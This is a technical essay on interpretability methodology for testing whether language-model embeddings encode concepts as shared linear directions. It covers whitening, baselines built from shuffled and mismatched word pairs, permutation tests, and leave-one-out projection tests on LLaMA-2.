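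(Σ⁻¹w)ᵀ Σ (Σ⁻¹z) = wᵀ Σ⁻¹ z

where w and z are the unembedding directions. The right-hand side is their causal inner product, so the check must agree with the angles already plotted.

### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) argue that near-orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence about concepts. They mainly criticize a follow-up by Park's group about categories such as "mammal" and "animal" in Gemma-2B. They reran its code on emotion words and found the words for joy close to orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They then got the same geometry with five made-up categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

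In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) added a theoretical argument and a further control. They found the same pattern after whitening in an untrained model with random unembedding vectors. They note that we should expect near-orthogonality by default, since the chance level of 1/√d is only 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

Whitening itself makes typical cosines this small. After whitening, token vectors have variance 1 in each of the d dimensions. The squared length of a token's vector then averages d, as does the squared dot product of two random tokens' vectors. A typical cosine is therefore about √d/d, or 1/√d, even in an untrained model.

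The critique weakens the evidence from angles between concepts, but its point about joy and sadness seems less damaging to claims about word pairs. If joy is at (1, 0) and sadness at (0, 1), the two are orthogonal, but they lie on opposite sides along the difference vector from sadness to joy, (1, −1). Counterfactual pairs test whether such difference vectors point in the same direction across pairs, which does not require the two classes to point in opposite directions.

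A reader's comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes a separate problem with the plots, which is that the words in a category help determine the axes on which they are plotted, so even a made-up category would look coherent. The same bias inflates the mean resultant length for short lists. Testing words that did not contribute to the direction can avoid this bias.

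Park's group responded to the objection with a baseline for their hierarchy results, which Lee and colleagues describe and criticise. The theory predicts that the vector from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the "animal" vector. The cosine between these vectors was close to zero, but not when a random category replaced "animal". Lee and colleagues reply that this contrast is largely trivial. If m is the vector for "mammal" and r is a random vector, m · r is close to zero in a high-dimensional space, so (m − r) · r is about −|r|², which can't be near zero unless r is. The baseline suggests that "mammal" has a component along "animal", but it isn't strong evidence for the predicted orthogonality.

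Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, computed causal inner products for 28 contrasts between languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They concede that near-orthogonality can arise from whitening alone, and focus on the pairs of contrasts that are not nearly orthogonal, which tend to follow known relations between languages. These exceptions are better evidence, since whitening does not explain why they would involve related languages. However, some of the overlap arises simply because contrasts that share a language also share word vectors.

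This objection doesn't imply that whitening creates agreement within a concept, because it explains only cosines near zero, and a shared direction requires cosines well above zero. If anything, whitening reduces such agreement. If the unembedding vectors were linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make the differences of any two pairs without a common word exactly orthogonal. Every concept made of such pairs, including male/female, would then have a c of 0. LLaMA-2 has about eight tokens per dimension, so the effect should be much weaker there.

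Untrained unembedding vectors are also a useful control here. If the pairs share no words, the differences between their untrained vectors should have a c close to zero both before and after whitening. Whitening alone therefore can't explain a clearly positive c in a trained model's whitened space. A low c is harder to interpret, because whitening may have shrunk the part of the differences that the pairs share.

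### Which inner product fits better?

Later studies have compared whitened and unwhitened vectors by other criteria, with mixed results. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) favours whitening, because a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks vectors down into a few active components) learned no meaningful features from an unwhitened unembedding matrix.

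In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), whitening made word vectors match people's ratings of the same words less closely. Without whitening, projections onto feature directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the ratings. The paper's proposed explanation is that human judgements draw on overlaps between features, which whitening removes. This is a serious concern for evaluative concepts, whose separability is already doubtful, but it matters less for a contrast such as singular/plural.

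*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports similar conclusions with and without whitening for the hierarchy of concepts in Gemma 2B. So although the Euclidean inner product fails in Park and colleagues' heatmaps for that model, it does not fail for every kind of structure in it.

Acharya and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether whitening helps to map concept directions from one language to another. They compared the true covariance matrix with fake ones that had the same variances along randomly chosen axes. Across 17 models and four language pairs, mapping with the true matrix beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and mapping with the fake matrices did so in 51.0%. The directions of the true covariance brought no measurable benefit for this task. The same control would work for agreement among word pairs, which this test didn't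 measure. If c rose as much with the fake axes as with the true ones, the increase would not be evidence for the causal theory.

In the same study, Acharya and colleagues measured how much of a vector's squared length lies along the axes where the vocabulary varies most, using four small models. Their index is positive if the vector leans towards those axes and negative if it leans away. It averaged about 0.07 for concept directions computed from unembedding vectors, and about −0.10 for differences between random tokens. Whitening shrinks the high-variance axes most, so if the unshared parts of the word-pair differences resemble random differences, whitening should shrink the shared part more than the unshared parts, and c should fall.

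That is only a prediction, and a lower c would not necessarily mean weaker evidence for a shared direction. Whitening also reduces the cosines between random differences, so agreement could fall and yet be easier to distinguish from chance. Acharya and colleagues found that directions computed from final-layer activations lean the opposite way, so the prediction does not apply to them.

Computing c for the same pairs under both inner products, each with its own baseline, would settle the question. Park and colleagues projected individual pairs onto their concept's direction, but only under the causal inner product, and Marinov and colleagues did the same for their language contrasts. Until someone makes this comparison for a given model, a value of c is hard to interpret without knowing which inner product was used. Agreement that appears under only one inner product should not count as a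 fact about the model itself, since an equivalent model with the same predictions could lack it.

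## What should the agreement be compared with?

Suppose the difference vectors of 50 word pairs have a mean pairwise cosine, c, of 0.2. This could be good evidence that the pairs share a direction, or almost none, depending on what c would be for pairs that lack the concept. Researchers choose these comparison pairs in several ways, some of which make the test harder, so whether a concept passes can depend on the choice.

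### Baselines from weak to strict

The weakest baseline uses random pairs, in which both words come from anywhere in the vocabulary. Either word is equally likely to come first, so each difference vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The expected cosine between two such differences is therefore zero, even if all the word vectors lie in a small part of the space. An uneven space makes the cosines vary more, as they would in a space with fewer dimensions. Random pairs show how large c could get by chance in a particular space, so beating them rules out little besides chance. Park and colleagues used 100,000 random pairs as the baseline for their projection test.

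A stricter baseline keeps the concept's words on one side of each pair and uses random words on the other, for example by pairing each country with a random word. The differences then all start in the same region, which may be enough to make them agree. If the true pairs agree more than these pairs do, the clustering of one class can't fully explain their agreement.

Another baseline pairs words from two coherent but mismatched classes, such as singular nouns and past-tense verbs, so that no relation links the words in a pair. If the counterfactual pairs agree more than these pairs do, that rules out the possibility that any two clusters of words would show the same agreement.

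Shuffled pairs use the same first and second words as the concept's true pairs but match them wrongly, such as France with Beijing and China with Paris. If the true pairs agree more than the shuffled ones, the extra agreement must depend on which word goes with which.

Finally, one can compare a concept's pairs with unrelated pairs that are equally far apart. Comparisons between different concepts need this control because differences between distant clusters agree more than differences between close ones, regardless of what the words mean. Shuffling pairs within a concept doesn't need it, since the distance between the two classes stays fixed.

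### How two separate classes produce agreement

*The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) criticised analogy tests partly because of how embeddings are trained. Fournier and colleagues cite Schluter's work for the point that training may simply group words into classes. A small calculation shows how much agreement such groups can produce.

Suppose the centres of two word classes are 1 apart. The words in each class scatter around their centre with an average squared distance of 1, spread evenly over many dimensions. Write m for the vector from the first centre to the second, aᵢ for the first word's deviation from its centre, and bᵢ for the second word's deviation. The difference vector of a pair is then

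dᵢ = m + bᵢ − aᵢ

If the partners are unrelated, the average dot product of two differences is |m|² = 1, because the deviations contribute nothing to it. The squared length of a difference averages 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The mean pairwise cosine is therefore about 1/3, however one pairs the words.

True partners usually have something in common besides their class. "King" and "queen", for instance, both have to do with monarchy. If the deviations of true partners have a correlation of 0.8, subtraction removes most of them, and the squared length of bᵢ − aᵢ averages 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 instead of 2. The mean pairwise cosine rises to 1/1.4, or 0.71. In general,

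c ≈ D² / (D² + 2s²(1 − ρ))

where D is the distance between the centres, s² is the average squared distance of a word from its centre, and ρ is the correlation between partners' deviations. Shuffling the partners brings ρ down to about 0 but doesn't affect D or s.

In the formula, the c of unrelated partners also rises with the distance between the centres. If the centres were 3 apart instead of 1, it would be 9/11, or 0.82, which is higher than the 0.71 of the well-matched partners above.

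The shared direction is m in both versions of the example because the average of the unscaled differences is the same however the words are paired. Testing whether the pairing matters therefore requires looking at the individual differences.

### The word2vec experiment

Fournier and colleagues measured the effect of shuffling on the 40 BATS relations in word2vec. Along with c, they used a *Pairing Consistency Score*, or PCS. For a relation with 50 pairs, one computes it as follows:

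1. Take the cosines between all the true difference vectors, which gives 1,225 values.
2. Keep the first words in place and permute the second words so that no word has its true partner. Compute the 1,225 cosines for this shuffled set.
3. Find the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. Statisticians know this as the area under the ROC curve.
4. Repeat with 50 shuffled sets and average the results.

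A PCS of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, while 0.5 means a true cosine is as likely to be lower than a shuffled one as higher. A score below 0.5 means the true cosines tend to be lower.

They built ten artificial sets of each kind for every relation. In the mismatched sets, they replaced a relation's second words with those of another relation, either of the same broad type or a different one. The table gives averages over the relations of each type.

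| Word pairs | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| c, shuffled partners | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| c, mismatched classes, same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| c, mismatched classes, different type | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| c, random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
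| c, random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
| PCS, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

Fully random pairs had a c of 0.000, and every artificial set had a PCS within 0.001 of 0.5, as it should. But pairs still showed agreement when only their first words or only their second words came from a coherent class. The agreement was higher when the second words did, which Fournier and colleagues take as a sign that the second words in BATS cluster more than the first.

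Only the inflectional relations had a higher c than all their baselines. The true encyclopedic pairs scored 0.198, lower than mismatched classes and slightly lower than sets with random first words, so a c of 0.2 in this space is not evidence that the vectors encode a relation. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched classes may be further apart, which fits the formula above.

Shuffling reduced the agreement from 0.295 to 0.111 for inflections, but only from 0.198 to 0.170 for encyclopedic relations. If we treat each type as a single relation, the formula gives a correlation ρ between partners' deviations of about 0.7 for inflections and 0.2 for encyclopedic relations. These rough estimates suggest that most of the encyclopedic agreement came from separate classes.

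The PCS shows the same pattern. It averaged 0.851 for inflectional relations, so a cosine from true pairs was usually higher than one from shuffled pairs. The average for encyclopedic relations was 0.559, only slightly above chance. However, an average over ten relations can hide large differences between them, since the encyclopedic type includes male/female as well as animals and their sounds. These results are also for static word embeddings (word2vec was one of six that the study compared), and the proportions may differ for unembedding vectors.

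The PCS also has a weakness, because it depends on how much the cosines vary as well as how large they are. Suppose true pairs have an average cosine of 0.05, shuffled pairs average 0, and both vary as much as cosines between isotropic random directions. The PCS would be about 0.73 in 300 dimensions but 0.99 in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, even though the agreement would be equally slight in both. A PCS should therefore always be reported with the values of c for the true and shuffled pairs.

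### Shuffling with other measures

Shuffling can change an estimated direction if the direction isn't a simple average. Researchers who study social bias in static word embeddings often use principal component analysis to find the line that best fits the difference vectors. The usual version includes each difference with both signs, so the share of variance on the first component equals the first singular value share S.

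In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) shuffled several published word lists before applying this method. They trained their embeddings on about ten weeks of *New York Times* articles and repeated the training on 20 resampled versions of the text. With correctly paired gender words, such as "man" and "woman", one component dominated, and the words that aligned best with it were recognisably gendered. After shuffling, no component dominated and the ranking of words by alignment was much less clear, although the variance was still more concentrated than for random pairs.

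For pairs such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling instead produced a component that explained more variance than before. For lists of Chinese and Hispanic names, it made no significant difference. Antoniak and Mimno conclude that researchers need to test the effect of the pairing rather than assume it.

The social-class result may be partly a product of the measure. If "richest" is paired with "poor" and "rich" with "poorest", the differences also contain the contrast between superlatives and plain adjectives, in opposite directions. S doesn't depend on sign, so these opposite contrasts would raise it, while they would lower c.

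True and shuffled pairs can be visibly separated for reasons other than direction. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) used UMAP to plot difference vectors of antonyms and synonyms from five embedding models, together with shuffled versions of both sets. UMAP draws high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping close neighbours together. The true pairs mostly appeared in different parts of the plot from the shuffled ones.

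But antonyms are poor candidates for a shared direction, because "hot" and "cold" differ in a different way from "big" and "small", and Luisto himself reads the literature as finding no such direction. The pattern also disappeared when he replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which ignores length. Perhaps true partners are closer together than shuffled ones, which makes their difference vectors shorter. His shuffled sets also drew words from either position in a pair, which removes any separation between first and second words as well as the correct pairings. For a directed concept such as male/female, that would be a much weaker baseline than permuting only the second words.

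### Controlling for distance

An experiment on NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, shows the effect of distance clearly. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) used the model's 600-million-parameter version and a list of basic concepts in 135 languages. He inserted each word into an English sentence frame ("I saw a … near the river") and took the vector that the model's encoder computed for it. The repeated cases in this design are languages, so the experiment tests whether the difference between the vectors for the words meaning "man" and "woman" points the same way in all 135.

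He measured consistency as the average cosine between each language's difference and the difference between the two concepts' centres, where a centre is a concept's average over languages. This measure averaged 0.84 over 22 concept pairs, which corresponds to a c of about 0.70. That is weaker support for shared directions than it appears, because the seven unrelated pairs used as controls, such as tree–red and stone–sleep, averaged 0.86, while the 15 related pairs averaged 0.82.

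The reason is that consistency largely followed the distance between the two centres, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 22 pairs. If the model gives "tree" nearly the same vector in every language and does the same for "red", all the tree–red differences must agree. Mathewson derives the relationship

consistency ≈ D / √(D² + σ²)

where D is the distance between the centres and σ² measures how much the individual languages' differences scatter around the central one. This is the square root of the class-separation formula, with σ² in place of 2s²(1 − ρ), because the comparison is with the average direction instead of between pairs.

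He then looked for what was left after accounting for distance, in three ways:

- **Residuals.** He fitted a line that predicts consistency from distance. Related pairs were on average 0.012 above it and unrelated pairs 0.025 below it. A related pair had the higher residual in 90 of the 105 possible comparisons (p = 0.003). The result held when he left each language out of the centres used to score it, and when he fitted a curve based on the formula.
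- **Matched controls.** He chose 15 new unrelated pairs with the same parts of speech and about the same distance between centres (10.74, against 10.18 for the related pairs). Consistency was now higher for the related pairs, at 0.82 against 0.78, though not by much (p = 0.045).
- **Coupled deviations.** He subtracted the average effect of each language and each concept, and checked whether what remained of the two words pointed the same way. The average cosine was 0.17 for related pairs and 0.00 for the seven original controls, with no overlap between the groups. Man–woman had the highest value, 0.35.

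Related and unrelated pairs do differ, but by far less than one would expect from the raw consistency of 0.84. The clearest result is that partners shift together from language to language, which makes their differences more consistent. These coupled deviations correspond to ρ in the word-pair formula. Words with similar meanings might shift together whether or not a model represents the contrast between them as a direction. The evidence also comes from one version of one model, and agreement across translations of a single pair doesn't imply agreement between different pairs, such as man–woman and king–queen.

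A matched comparison also matters when a test measures a model's outputs instead of its vectors. *Counterfactual prompting* means changing one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and seeing whether the model's output changes. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effects of such changes with those of paraphrases that alter a similar share of the tokens. On one medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests were significant against this baseline. An effect that looks specific to a concept can come from changing that much of the prompt, regardless of the concept.

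### Permuting pairs, not cosines

Fifty word pairs yield 1,225 cosines between their difference vectors. Each vector enters 49 of these cosines, so one badly aligned pair lowers 49 values at once. When the pairs share a direction to varying degrees, the cosines are correlated and the effective sample size is much closer to 50 than to 1,225.

For example, suppose the cosines between 50 differences and their shared direction average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average has a standard error of 0.15/√50, or 0.021. Since c is roughly the square of this average, its standard error is about 2 × 0.55 × 0.021, or 0.023. In a 300-dimensional space, treating the 1,225 pairwise cosines as independent would give a standard error below 0.004.

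A permutation test avoids this error by shuffling the words and recomputing everything else. To test whether the correct partners matter, one permutes the second words, computes the new differences and their c, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with c at least as high as for the true pairs) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, use the same principle for a related question, whether embeddings are sums of parts that represent attributes. They shuffle whole rows of the table that lists each item's attributes, so each item gets another item's complete description. For sentence embeddings they ran 100 shuffles, and the true correlations were higher than the shuffled ones (p < 0.01). By the formula above, the smallest p-value possible with 100 shuffles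 is 1/101, just under 0.01.

When the list of word pairs is short, p can't be very small, however many shuffles are run. Four pairs, the fewest Park and colleagues had for any concept, can be arranged in only 24 ways, so p can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. Their 11 male/female pairs can be arranged in almost 40 million ways.

To test whether the pairs share any direction at all, one can reverse a random selection of the difference vectors and recompute c. If neither side of the pairs differs systematically from the other, the vectors should agree as well after the reversals as before. Permuting partners does not test this, because the shuffled pairs keep the separation between the classes. A concept could therefore pass the reversal test easily and fail the permutation test.

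Mathewson handles a similar dependence elsewhere in his study, where he correlates distances between languages in the model with distances between their word forms. A test that treated 321 pairs of related languages as independent gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁰. Permuting the languages within their subfamilies gave 0.0001, the lowest value possible with his 9,999 permutations. The correlation is still significant, but the first p-value greatly overstates the evidence for it.

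The *bootstrap* gives a margin of error for c. One draws n pairs from the list with replacement, recomputes c, and repeats this many times to see how much c varies. Some pairs will appear more than once in a sample, and the cosine between a difference and its own copy is 1. One has to leave these comparisons out, as Mathewson does when he resamples concepts, or a list of 11 pairs with a c of 0.3 would appear to have a c of about 0.36. Pairs that share a word, such as two countries with the same language, are not independent, so resampling them as a group is safer.

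### Does a concept need matching partners?

One could argue that matching each word with its correct partner doesn't matter when a concept has only two values. Male/female divides words into two classes, and the direction from the centre of one class to the centre of the other is a good gender direction. Pairing "queen" with "king" rather than "uncle" would then reflect the words' connection to monarchy rather than gender.

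Many methods need only this kind of class-level direction. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) computes a direction for each word by comparing pictures that contain the word with pictures in which its lettering is scrambled. It treats the mean of these paired differences as the same kind of estimate as a difference between two group averages. The qualitative conclusions were the same when the scrambled pictures were not subtracted.

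A class-level direction contains everything that distinguishes the two lists on average. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for the direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. Earlier work took the two kinds of request from separate datasets, so other differences between the datasets can end up in the direction. It proposes building pairs from the same template and changing only the phrase that causes the refusal. This helps because both groups then contain the same templates, however the partners are shuffled. Counterfactual pairs can therefore improve a direction even when the pairing itself has no effect on the average.

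The cone claim, however, does require matching partners, because a step between wrong partners contains more than a positive multiple of the shared vector v:

queen − man = (queen − king) + (king − man)

The last term is the difference between a king and an ordinary man, and there is no reason to expect it to point along v. If the cone claim held exactly, the true differences would be parallel, and the shuffled ones would not be unless all the words lay on a single line. If a concept's shuffled pairs agree as well as its true pairs, the concept may still have a useful class-level direction, but this result does not support the claim that partners differ only along that direction.

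How much this counts against a concept depends on whether its words have natural partners. No Chinese name is the counterpart of a particular Hispanic name, so one could at most find a direction between the two classes. But a singular noun has one correct plural, and "capital of" links particular countries to particular cities. For such relations, Fournier and colleagues want the common direction to lead from France to Paris, or at least to pass closer to Paris than to any other capital.

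## What does a leave-one-out projection test show?

The cone claim says that the difference vector of every pair points along a single concept direction. Researchers don't know that direction beforehand, so they estimate it by averaging the difference vectors and then check how well each one lines up with the average. This is circular, because the average includes the vector being checked, which shifts the average towards it. A leave-one-out test avoids the problem by comparing each difference vector with a direction estimated from all the other pairs.

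### How much agreement the circularity creates

Take n difference vectors of length one, and suppose that every two of them have the same cosine c. The cosine between one of them and the average of all n is the mean resultant length:

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For the average of the other n − 1 vectors, the calculation is slightly different. The vector we left out has a dot product of (n − 1)c with their sum, and the squared length of that sum is (n − 1)(1 + (n − 2)c). The cosine is therefore

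c √((n − 1) / (1 + (n − 2)c))

The table uses the shortest list of Park and colleagues (4 pairs), their male/female list (11) and their longest list (63).

| Pairs | c | Cosine with the average of all pairs | Cosine with the average of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 63 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 63 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

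When c is 0, leaving each pair out removes the apparent agreement completely. With 63 pairs the correction is much smaller than with four.

The corrected figure is somewhat too low when the pairs do share a direction. With a c of 0.3, each difference has a cosine of √0.3, or 0.55, with the true shared direction. With four pairs, the test estimates that direction poorly, from three noisy differences, so the leave-one-out cosine is 0.41. The test is therefore conservative for short lists, and its results aren't directly comparable between lists of different lengths. The mean pairwise cosine avoids both problems.

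### The procedure

1. Put every pair in the same order, such as male first and female second, and compute the difference vectors d₁ to dₙ.
2. Choose an inner product, since both lengths and angles depend on it.
3. Set pair i aside. Average the other n − 1 differences and divide the result by its length. This gives a direction v₍₋ᵢ₎ that owes nothing to pair i.
4. Take the inner product of v₍₋ᵢ₎ and dᵢ. This is the projection of pair i, or how far the step from its first word to its second goes in the direction set by the other pairs.
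5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every pair.
6. Draw many random word pairs from the vocabulary and project their differences onto the concept direction. These pairs played no part in estimating it, so there is nothing to leave out.
7. Compare the two sets of projections.

If the cone claim held exactly, each projection would equal the full length of its difference vector. A projection of zero means the pair's difference is at right angles to the direction the other pairs share, and a negative projection means it points partly in the opposite direction.

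The projections are not independent, because with 11 pairs, any two leave-one-out directions share nine of their ten pairs. A permutation test is therefore safer than a t-test here too.

### The experiment on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues ran this test on the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2-7B. They used the causal inner product, 27 concepts and a baseline of 100,000 random word pairs. Restricting the lists to single-token words left 641 pairs in total.

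| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Examples | Pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb inflections | 6 | accept : accepts; adding : added | 27 to 47 |
| Derived words | 6 | agree : agreement; able : unable | 5 to 18 |
| Other grammar and spelling | 5 | album : albums; he : his; always : Always | 4 to 63 |
| Relations of meaning | 5 | actor : actress; Austria : Vienna; ant : black; bus : seats; brief : long | 11 to 21 |
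| Word frequency | 1 | bad : terrible | 32 |
| Translation | 4 | April : avril; ami : Freund | 22 to 46 |

The single-token rule favours short, common words. BATS lists 50 pairs for each relation, but only six remained for verbs and their "-able" adjectives, and five for adjectives and their "un-" opposites. A result for these words may not hold for rarer ones.

For nearly every concept, the counterfactual pairs had projections well to the right of the random pairs'. Park and colleagues call this a "strong right skew" and consider it consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. The exception is thing/part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". They conclude that this concept does not appear to have a linear representation.

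It is unclear how many concepts failed. Park and colleagues call thing/part the "sole exception" in the main text, but write in the appendix that "some concepts, such as" thing/part are not encoded in the unembedding space. They present only histograms, with no average projection, measure of overlap with the random pairs or significance test, so readers have to judge by eye. The histogram for pronouns and their possessives contains just four values.

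The tests of the 27 concepts are also not independent, because some concepts share words. The six verb inflections are every pairing of four verb forms ("accept", "accepts", "accepting", "accepted"), so they share many word vectors. The four translation concepts likewise reuse words from the same four languages.

*Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a poster by Park, Choe and Veitch about the study, lists France–Paris, Egypt–Cairo and Japan–Tokyo among the counterfactual pairs for country/capital, and happy–chairs, jump–April and wrote–volcano among the random pairs. The poster concludes that the counterfactual differences are "more parallel" to the concept direction than the random ones. But the study compared projections, which depend on the length of each difference as well as its direction.

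### What the histograms hide

Park and colleagues do not report cosines for individual pairs, but one can derive the scale of their histograms from the inner product they used. The derivation below, which is not a result of their experiment, shows how large a cosine a large projection implies.

In the whitened space, the vocabulary has variance 1 in every direction, so the difference between two independently drawn tokens has variance 2. Its projection onto any unit vector has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, whatever the concept. The random pairs should therefore have about the same spread in all 27 histograms.

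The squared length of a random difference averages 2 per dimension, or 8,192 in 4,096 dimensions. A typical random difference is therefore about 90 long, but its projection onto the concept direction is usually between −3 and 3. A counterfactual difference of the same length with a projection of 7 has a projection five standard deviations above the random average, yet its cosine with the concept direction is only 0.08.

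For differences of this length, the cosine is the number of standard deviations divided by 64, so we can work out how a very weak common direction would look in the histograms. Suppose c is 0.02. By the formula for the leave-one-out cosine, a concept with 11 pairs would have an average cosine of 0.06, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the random pairs. With 63 pairs, the average would be 0.11, or 6.8 standard deviations. Both would look like clear successes, and the longer list would look more successful even though the agreement is the same.

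The actual cosines are probably higher than this, because the words in a counterfactual pair have much in common, so their difference should be shorter than that of a random pair. A projection of 10 corresponds to a cosine of 0.11 if the difference has length 90, 0.22 if it has length 45 and 0.50 if it has length 20. The histograms do not show these lengths, but anyone who repeats the test can get the cosines with little extra work by dividing each projection by the length of its difference.

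Under the standard dot product, the baseline would vary between concepts. The standard deviation of the random projections would be √(2vᵀΣv), where v is the concept direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary. In the models that Acharya and colleagues studied, concept directions lean towards the high-variance axes, so the random projections would tend to spread more widely along concept directions than along arbitrary ones. This would make a raw projection even harder to interpret.

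### Ways to pass without one shared direction

Pairs drawn from two separate classes of words may score higher than random pairs no matter how the words are matched, and the projection test is particularly weak at distinguishing correct partners from shuffled ones. If the direction is computed from all the pairs, the average projection equals the length of the average difference vector, which doesn't change when the partners are shuffled.

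Leaving pairs out changes this somewhat for short lists. Mismatched partners have longer and noisier differences, which makes the estimated direction worse and the projections smaller. The effect fades as the list grows.

Suppose that the centres of two word classes are 13 apart in the whitened space, a seventh of the length of a random difference. Suppose also that 50 words from one class are paired at random with 50 from the other, and that their differences are about as long as those of random pairs. The leave-one-out projections would average about 9, or 6.5 standard deviations above the baseline, even though no word has its proper partner.

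The thing/colour concept may have passed the test in this way. According to the main text, it has a linear representation, but "ant" and "black" are hardly a counterfactual pair. Colour words probably lie close together, so the vectors from things to their colours would point in roughly the same direction even if the model stored no link between ants and the colour black.

The natural remedy is to compare the true pairs with shuffled pairs, but this works only if one compares cosines. In the earlier example of two classes whose centres are 1 apart, the average projection is close to 1 for both true and shuffled pairs when there are many pairs. The typical cosine with the shared direction is 0.85 for differences between true partners and 0.58 for differences between shuffled partners.

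Near-duplicate pairs are another problem. A male/female list might contain both "man"/"woman" and "men"/"women", which share their stems. If the test leaves out the singular pair, the plural pair is still in the average, so the test isn't comparing "man"/"woman" only with unrelated words.

Pairs that share a whole word have the same effect, and its size can be calculated. If two pairs end in the same word, their difference vectors have a cosine of 0.5 even when the three words involved are unrelated, provided that the word vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. Suppose a list pairs 21 things with seven colours, three things to each colour, and has no other structure. Every difference then has a leave-one-out cosine of 0.16, which in LLaMA-2's whitened space would be about 10 standard deviations above the random pairs.

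Leaving out whole groups of pairs fixes this. In this example, leaving out all three pairs that end in "black" when testing any one of them lowers the cosine to 0. For grammatical pairs, a group would contain all pairs built from the same stem, including capitalised versions.

A concept with two directions can also pass the test. Suppose ten pairs point exactly along one direction and ten others point exactly along a second direction at right angles to it. For each pair, nine of the remaining 19 pairs point in the same direction and ten point in the other, so its leave-one-out cosine is 9/√181, or about 0.67. All 20 pairs have this same cosine, so a histogram would have a single peak far from zero. The cosines between individual pairs would show the split, because each is either 0 or 1.

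Finally, the pairs may share a direction that represents a different concept from the one intended. Nguyen and Leng point out that a pair of tokens can correspond to several concepts. "Bad" and "terrible", the example that Park and colleagues give for frequent/infrequent, also differ in how strong a judgement they express. If most pairs in the list differ in both ways, leaving one out won't separate frequency from strength. Separating them would take pairs in which the rarer word is milder.

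### Reconstructing whole vectors

Guo and colleagues combine leave-one-out with a stronger baseline. They predict an item's entire embedding, not just the direction of a difference. They represent each item as a row of zeros and ones marking which attributes it has, and assume that its embedding is the sum of one vector for each attribute it has. In matrix form this is AX = U, where A holds the attribute rows, U the embeddings and X the unknown attribute vectors.

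For each item, the test removes its row from A and U, finds the best-fitting X from the remaining rows, and adds up the vectors of the missing item's attributes to predict its embedding. It compares the prediction with the actual embedding by squared distance, by cosine, and by whether the actual embedding is among the prediction's nearest neighbours. The baseline repeats the whole procedure after each of 100 shuffles of the rows of A.

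The assumption that embeddings are exact sums is stricter than the cone claim. If it held, replacing "male" with "female" would always add the same vector, so the difference vectors would all have the same length as well as the same direction.

Their main test used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with a digital assistant, labelled with 47 concepts such as "location" and "genre". They averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gave one row for each of the 90 combinations. Leaving out a row therefore removes every sentence with that combination. Word-pair tests need this kind of group-wise exclusion.

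| Embeddings | Cosine, true | Cosine, shuffled | Gain as a share of the possible gain | In nearest five, true | In nearest five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (a sentence-embedding model) | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small) | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 52% | 5% |

All the true scores were significantly better than the shuffled ones (p < 0.01). Each cosine still needs to be compared with its own baseline. For Llama, wrong descriptions already gave a cosine of 0.82, so the true score of 0.94 is weaker evidence of accurate reconstruction than it would be on its own. The baseline is presumably high because Llama's sentence embeddings all point in similar directions.

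How Llama compares with the other two depends on the measure. Guo and colleagues see its improvement over shuffling as less substantial, which is true of the raw cosines and of retrieval. But Llama does best on the measure in the table's middle column, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain. Guo and colleagues use the same correction to compare SBERT's layers.

Results for single words were weaker. Guo and colleagues split 278 words into roots and suffixes, such as "weight" + "y" + "ly" for "weightily", and reconstructed each word's word2vec vector by adding vectors for its parts. The average cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual vectors was 0.44, higher than in any of the shuffled runs. The squared error was 39.85, only 9% below the best shuffled result of 43.91. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the sums leave out a fair amount of the information in the word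 vectors.

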